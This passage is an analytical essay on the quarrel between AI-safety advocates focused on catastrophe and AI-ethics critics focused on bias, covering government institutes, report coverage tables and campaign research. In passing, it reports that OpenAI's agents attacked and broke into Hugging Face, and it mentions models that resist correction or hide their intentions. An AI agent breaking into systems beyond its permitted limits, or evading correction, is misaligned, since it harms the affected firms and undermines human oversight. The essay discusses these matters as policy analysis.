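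Elsewhere, politicians who heard the warnings still paid attention to present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued the same week, covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as the most powerful models. Joy Buolamwini, Gebru's co-author on *Gender Shades*, called it "quite comprehensive". In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk, partly because it overlooked dangers from smaller models. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords said apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers.

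The Lords' list of urgent dangers included cyber attacks, terrorist content and disinformation. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that neither fear of apocalypse nor the usual list of immediate harms describes the problem well for poorer countries. It notes that disinformation campaigns were under way in Kenya before large language models existed.

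Bills on both kinds of harm tend to fail for the same reason. Newsom worried that the bill on catastrophic risk would burden California's AI companies. In March 2025 Glenn Youngkin, the governor of Virginia, vetoed a bill against discrimination by AI systems in matters such as hiring and lending, also saying it would burden business. Neither governor rejected one kind of bill because the other was more urgent. This fits another of Narayanan's remarks, that the safety and ethics camps had repeatedly benefited from each other's efforts since Biden's order, though they were generally unwilling to cooperate. Two safety researchers, Jan Brauner and Alan Chan, had urged readers to discuss both kinds of harm as early as August 2023, though the title of their article put doomsday risks first (Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*).

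### From safety to security

The strongest evidence for the critics came in 2025, when a government institute with limited staff had to choose which risks to study. Britain had set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023 to test the most advanced models. In February 2024 the institute reported, among its first results, that models could produce biased outcomes. A year later Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government's announcement said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" but on the most serious risks. It would study how criminals and hostile states might use AI for chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It also kept its research on loss of control.

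This is a rare case of a government dropping a present harm by name while keeping the catastrophic ones. But fraud and child abuse are present harms too, and the institute gained a new team to work on criminal misuse. The government separated dangers that concern the police and security services from those that concern equality law. The institute's remit covers a woman who loses her savings to a cloned voice, but not one whom a hiring program rejects because of her sex.

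Warnings of extinction are only part of the explanation. They helped to create the institute and made it easier to describe bias as less than a serious risk, but the timing suggests another cause. Three days before the announcement, the American vice-president, JD Vance, had told a summit in Paris that he had not come to talk about AI safety, and Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the summit's declaration on inclusive AI. The British government wanted good relations with Washington and investment from American technology companies, which gave the minister reason to drop both the word "safety" and the subject of bias, whatever he thought about superintelligence.

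It is even harder to blame fear of extinction for events in the United States. On his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Biden's order, including its provisions on both powerful models and discrimination. In March 2025 Wired reported that the government had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from its instructions to researchers working with the American AI Safety Institute, and had asked them instead to work on reducing "ideological bias". In June the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre still tests whether models could help with cyber attacks and weapons, and also assesses AI from rival countries.

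Safety and fairness both lost official attention in Washington. If they had been competing for a fixed amount of it, one should have gained when the other lost. Some safety advocates make the opposite complaint to DAIR's. They think officials who disliked diversity programmes came to distrust the word "safety" because they associated it with research on bias.

The distraction argument therefore holds only in a narrower form than the one DAIR published in 2023. There is little sign that warnings of extinction make the public care less about bias, or that they have reduced research on it or its funding. But officials can use the language of catastrophe to exclude discrimination from an agency's remit, as they did in Britain. Gebru's 2026 complaint describes this better than her earlier one because she directed it at national security. Treating AI as a security matter also limits who can see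 the evidence. An audit like *Gender Shades* is useful because anyone can read it, including the people whose faces the software misread, whereas a government that tests whether a model can help make biological weapons has good reason to keep much of the result secret.

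## How the field has responded to the critics

Since 2023, several scholars have proposed broadening the field of AI safety. Meanwhile, the field's official lists of dangers have covered discrimination less. One example is the British government's decision to drop bias from its institute's work. Both developments followed years of criticism, but that doesn't show the critics caused either. A paper that cites the dispute as its reason for a change in approach is better evidence of their influence than timing.

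### Which dangers make the official lists

The field's most authoritative survey has become narrower. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) divide the dangers into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which come from the spread of AI across society. They note that the first edition, published in January 2025, also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to that edition, praised its breadth but argued that the field's approach was too technical.

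The second edition also includes a table of the dangers that twelve AI companies cover in their safety frameworks. A danger counts as covered if the company names it or something very close to it.

| Danger | 2025 report | 2026 report | Company frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological or chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | 11 of 12 |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | 11 of 12 |
| Loss of control, or AI that acts or does AI research on its own | Yes | Yes | 9 of 12 |
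| Manipulation | Yes | Yes | 3 of 12 |
| Discrimination | Yes | No | 2 of 12 |
| Lost jobs | Yes | Yes | None |
| Privacy, copyright and the environment | Yes | No | None |

These are the frameworks as they stood at the end of 2025. Companies revise them often, and Anthropic rewrote its own in February 2026.

Bengio writes in his foreword that, after consulting widely, he and his colleagues limited the report to "emerging risks", which come from the most capable systems and are the least understood. They expected a new United Nations scientific panel to deal with fairness and human rights. This division of work is sensible but doesn't fully explain what they left out. The 2026 edition still covers fraud, fake sexual images and lonely people's attachment to chatbots, all of which are happening now. Some discrimination is also new. In 2024 Valentin Hofmann and colleagues, whom *Whose Safety?*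 cites, found that language models judged speakers of African American English more harshly even when the models produced nothing openly racist.

Two people who want the field to be broader helped with the narrower report. Alondra Nelson, who led the Biden White House's work on an "AI Bill of Rights", was a senior adviser, and the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh belonged to the writing group. The field evidently consults such people, but the report still dropped bias as a topic.

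Nvidia and Cohere, the two companies whose frameworks cover discrimination, may have included it for reasons other than the critics' objections. Both refer to unlawful discrimination, which suggests that their lawyers influenced the wording at least as much as any critic did. Cohere sells mainly to businesses, which customers and job applicants can sue. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Nvidia as saying that it keeps a collection of hazards drawn partly from databases of real incidents. Nvidia used a separate analysis for its most advanced models, but staff who already kept such records may have been more likely to consider bias. Nvidia's safeguard is also limited, because the company scores each model's risk from one to five and only a model with the top score needs an independent committee's approval.

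The other ten companies may still test for bias. Under its framework, for example, Microsoft refers models with low or medium risk to its separate Responsible AI programme. But companies use their frameworks to commit to holding a model back under certain conditions, and OpenAI promises to halt development in the worst cases. Most companies make no such commitment for any finding of bias. Halting all work on a model because it ranks job applicants unfairly would be excessive, but a company could promise not to sell it for hiring until engineers had fixed the fault.

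### Campaigning on jobs and children

Some campaigners who fear extinction now advise against leading with it. In November 2025 Trippenbach and colleagues, from the Seismic Foundation and two other organisations, published the test of campaign messages in which messages about extinction did badly. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, participants picked the most and least compelling of four messages.

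Messages about jobs ranked first and those about children second. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, while people more often picked those about inequality, mental health and extinction as the least compelling. According to the paper's abstract, extinction did worst in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it did slightly better, ranking last or second last in most groups and fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

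Making people choose between messages is better than asking them to rate each one, but it only compares the messages with one another. The winner might still persuade very few people to sign a petition. Each theme had three messages, so the wording of a single message can also affect the theme's result. Without one line about an AI therapist, people would have picked the mental health messages as best about as often as worst.

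These results give the critics little support, since inequality, the theme closest to their concerns, also did badly. Trippenbach and colleagues also base their advice on psychology rather than the critics' arguments. They say people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and pay most attention to what affects their own lives, though they admit they haven't tested these explanations on AI.

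Some AI safety campaigners hope that anger over teenagers who killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots will lead to independent audits, legal liability and safety tests, which governments could later use against greater dangers. They concede that the public might get only shallow measures, such as parental controls. A parent who cares about these deaths for their own sake can support the same laws, but has reason to wonder whether the campaigners will lose interest once the laws have passed.

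### Proposals for a broader field

Seth Lazar, a philosopher, and Alondra Nelson made the best-known proposal in *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in *Science* in July 2023. They observed that AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from existing products. They argued that the technical agenda then taking shape could not answer the most important questions, and that only a "sociotechnical" approach could limit the dangers of advanced AI, present or future. Lazar explains in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* that this means studying an AI system as part of the social system around it.

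Suppose a hospital buys a chatbot that suggests doses of medicine. Engineers can measure how often it is wrong, but patients' safety also depends on how many patients each nurse looks after, whether nurses have time to check the suggestions, and who is answerable for a mistake. The same reasoning applies to loss of control. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face partly because of how the company had set up its test, so studying the model alone would miss part of the cause. Researchers would still need technical work to learn whether a model hides its intentions, and the proposal does not rule that out.

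The broader definition of safety predates the dispute over ChatGPT. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, points out that the AI Bill of Rights, published in 2022, treated discrimination as a safety issue and called for independent audits. Nelson was defending a definition that the White House had already used. Others have since tried to put the idea into practice. *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* proposes topics that both camps could work on. According to Stanford Ethics in Society, participants in a workshop that Lazar co-organised noticed that community advocacy groups were missing from much AI safety work, but were unsure what role such groups should have.

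In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue that the field was always broader than its reputation. They warn that equating AI safety with preventing extinction could make researchers with other motivations feel excluded, lead the public to think that the field deals only with extinction, and cause people who doubt that risk to resist useful safety measures. They refer to criticism of effective altruism and longtermism and to the "divisive and sometimes unhealthy atmosphere" among researchers, so the dispute clearly influenced their proposal.

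Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh base their argument on a review of mainly peer-reviewed research published up to November 2023. They found 2,783 papers, kept 383 and sorted them into eight types of risk. The largest group concerned noise and outliers, such as mislabelled pictures that spoil a classifier's training, and the smallest concerned undesirable behaviour, such as a system that resists correction. They conclude that most of this work continues an engineering tradition that made aircraft and medicines safer.

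The breadth they found comes partly from how they searched. They looked for papers on AI with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", so research on noisy data counted as AI safety. They also left out the online forums and most of the unpublished papers in which people discuss extinction. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro put general reliability in a separate category and so found a much narrower field, though neither count can show what AI safety ought to include.

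This kind of breadth also gives the critics little of what they want. None of the eight types of risk is discrimination, so a researcher could agree that AI safety is a branch of engineering and still ignore a program that wrongly rejects a tenant. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) comes closer to the critics' position. It defines the field as the effort to prevent or reduce any harm from AI, including bias, misinformation and loss of privacy, and argues for judging each effort on its merits. By that definition, Buolamwini and Gebru's audit of face software is a classic work of AI safety, though they might not call it that.

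Black in AI Safety and Ethics, or BASE, is trying to change who works on AI safety. About two months after its launch, it reported that its online community had more than 250 members and that it had received over 400 expressions of interest in its research fellowship. This is some evidence that Black researchers are scarce in AI safety for reasons other than lack of interest. On BASE's fundraising page, *Creating a Stronger Pipeline into Technical AI Safety Research*, volunteer mentor Erik Leklem explained that he was helping because he worried that without people from under-represented groups and regions, the field would produce solutions of limited scope and effect. Harding made a similar argument about assumptions that all members of a profession share.

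A BASE fellowship supported Silva's work on *Whose Safety?*, which attacks AI safety more fiercely than many outsiders do. Cremer and Kemp had reported in 2021 that colleagues feared losing donors over much milder criticism. The fellowship shows that someone can now enter the field as its critic, though others in the field may still fear losing donors.

### Harms that accumulate

Kasirzadeh has also proposed a way present harms could become an existential risk. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), she distinguishes a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, from an accumulative one, in which smaller harms, usually called ethical or social risks, build up until they pass a critical threshold. For example, faked videos might weaken trust in the news while cyberattacks damaged banks and surveillance discouraged protest, until a society could no longer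 recover from a shock it would once have survived. Ord, whom she quotes, defines an existential catastrophe as a "single decisive event", which excludes the accumulative kind.

An invented example shows how this could matter. Suppose a society faces 20 serious crises in a century and has a 0.1% chance of collapsing for good in each. Its chance of collapse over the century is:

1 − 0.999²⁰ ≈ 2%

If AI weakens its courts, press and elections so that the chance in each crisis rises to 0.5%, the result is:

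1 − 0.995²⁰ ≈ 9.5%

AI need not cause any of the crises. But nobody knows the real figures or thresholds, so the hypothesis is at least as hard to test as the one about superintelligence.

Kasirzadeh's distinction also treats discrimination as a reason for concern because it could make collapse likelier, which is awkward. Slavery lasted for centuries in societies that were horribly unjust and quite stable. If a biased lending program harms thousands of people without making collapse any likelier, the distinction adds nothing to the case against it. The critics would say that the harm to those people is reason enough to act.

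Safety researchers had already considered gradual catastrophes. In 2019 Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, described a world in which people slowly lose influence to systems that pursue whatever is easy to measure. Kasirzadeh added harms that ethics researchers study, and some safety writers have adopted the terms she uses. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) has separate headings for "decisive" and "accumulative" systemic risks. The accumulative risks it lists are the erosion of knowledge, concentrated power, mass unemployment, values that become permanent, and people's growing dependence on machines. It has no separate heading for discrimination.

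### Why some people on both sides refuse

Eliezer Yudkowsky sees the broader definition of AI safety as a threat. Albergotti (2024) reports in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* that Yudkowsky wants separate names for keeping AI from killing everyone and for making banks' AI lend fairly, because they are different problems. He also said that most researchers on bias had been scornful of the risk of extinction. He guessed, without offering evidence, that they were trying to broaden every term for work against extinction to stop that work. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute asked, more mildly, that people name the particular danger they mean.

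Nelson replied in the same article that academics and company safety teams had used the term broadly from the start, and that the British government had narrowed it. She and Yudkowsky seem to be describing different groups that used the same term, so its history is no basis for deciding who should have it now.

Albergotti sides with Yudkowsky. He asks readers to imagine that the US workplace safety agency also had to prevent discrimination, retrain workers and cut carbon emissions. He also feared that conservatives would come to see AI safety as "woke AI", and some safety advocates think this later happened in Washington. His comparison is a good argument for giving safety and bias to different bodies, but it doesn't justify taking bias away from one body without saying who will deal with it instead.

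Critics who reject merging AI safety with AI ethics mostly do so because it would lend credibility to ideas they think worthless. Bender (2023), in *Talking about a 'schism' is ahistorical*, denies that the two were ever one field that could split. In the opening, reprinted by OODA Loop, she contrasts people frightened by "fantasies of all-powerful 'AIs'" with people who expose actual harm. In her view, merging them as equals would treat a fantasy as a branch of scholarship. If "AI" names no coherent set of technologies, as she argues again in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a joint field would also lack a clear subject.

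In November 2023 the American vice-president, Kamala Harris, defined AI safety to include present harms to individuals and communities as well as threats to humanity. In *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, Brian Chen (2023), the policy director of the research institute Data & Society, was still wary because her speech centred policy on "safe AI". A police force might buy a face recognition system that makes no mistakes and passes every safety test, and the people it tracks might still object to the surveillance. Gebru and Torres have a similar objection to efforts to make AGI safe, since anyone who joins one has partly accepted that somebody will build AGI.

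These refusals don't stop people from working together on a particular law. In *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, a safety researcher imagines how the quarrel will puzzle historians. Ethicists mistake safety people for accelerationists, accelerationists mistake safety people for ethicists, and the safety people, with the obvious exception of Yudkowsky, want to be friends with both.

### The left divides over the danger

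In April 2026 The Nation (2026), a leading magazine of the American left, published a special section on AI. It covered much the same subjects as the critics: the wealth and power of technology billionaires, lost jobs, surveillance, and military and police uses of AI. But in September, after the attack on Hugging Face, an article in the magazine criticized progressive "AI risk deniers" and counted Bender and Gebru among them.

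The article objects mainly to the idea that warnings of doom are advertising. It grants that the warnings don't seem to have deterred investors, but finds no clear sign that they have attracted any. They don't seem to have won the public over to AI either. The article cites a Pew poll in which the share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2026. It adds that agents can be dangerous without going rogue, because somebody could deliberately use a similar swarm to attack the controls of a water plant.

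It also reports that Gebru, when asked to debunk an account of the attack, wrote on X that she hadn't spent decades on research to "waste my time to talk about the Cookie Monster not being real". Her impatience is understandable after years of such requests, but by then investigators had documented what the agents did, and her joke doesn't rebut their report.

The word "deniers" is too strong, however. In *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, the historian Rutger Bregman openly compares AI sceptics to climate deniers, who first denied that the planet was warming and later that people were to blame. Some sceptics have retreated in the same way over what AI can do. But climate scientists have long records of temperature, while someone who rejects Hubinger's 10% is disputing a forecast.

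Other progressives had moved earlier. An opinion piece on Common Dreams praises Senator Bernie Sanders for bringing American and Chinese experts to the Capitol on 29 April to discuss uncontrolled AI, almost three months before OpenAI disclosed the attack. Some conservatives sound like Bender. The Daily Wire's *Only a Few People Win From AI Hysteria. Everyone Else Loses* dismisses Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, as a newcomer without specialised knowledge and complains that reporters took him seriously. A few articles can't show how many people on either side have changed their minds, but they do show that each camp has supporters on both the left and the right.

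The Nation's September article also agrees with Bender and Gebru more than its headline suggests. It calls the companies' engineers "hype-addled" and not remotely competent to handle the dangers they have created. It argues that governments should regulate aggressively, and criticizes most of the remedies proposed by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, for being voluntary.

### What both sides ask governments to do

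*Views on AI aren't binary* traces much of the quarrel to disagreement over how likely AI is to escape human control. It also finds that the two camps support many of the same policies and that both think technology companies usually fail to take their responsibilities seriously. The camps can most easily agree on policies that make sense whatever the chance of losing control. Trippenbach and colleagues hope for measures of this kind, and Gebru, Bender and their co-authors on "Stochastic Parrots" asked for two of them, disclosure and accountability, in 2023.

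| Policy | Use against present harm | Use against catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Compare a hiring program's decisions by race and sex | Check whether a model can help someone make a weapon |
| Company liability | Let a wrongly rejected tenant claim damages | Make a company pay when its agents break into another firm |
| Tests before release | See how a chatbot responds to a suicidal teenager | See whether an agent stays within its permitted limits |
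| Disclosure | Show whose writing and pictures trained a model | Report dangerous test results and accidents |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Let staff report bias without losing their jobs | Let staff report that managers ignored a warning |

People can support the same policy by name and still disagree about what it should cover. Bengio and colleagues report that no standardised outside audits of the safety frameworks exist yet. If a government created them, and auditors checked only whether companies had kept their own promises, they would find nothing about bias at the ten companies that promise nothing about it. California has passed SB 53, which requires incident reporting and transparency about safety frameworks. The public will learn more from it about biological weapons than about discrimination, because most frameworks cover the former.

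Liability avoids this problem because the injured person decides what to sue over, whether or not a company has listed the harm beforehand. A tenant could sue over a biased program, and Hugging Face could sue over a break-in, under the same general rule. But liability works only if somebody survives to sue and the company can afford to pay, so people who fear extinction also want rules that apply before anything goes wrong.
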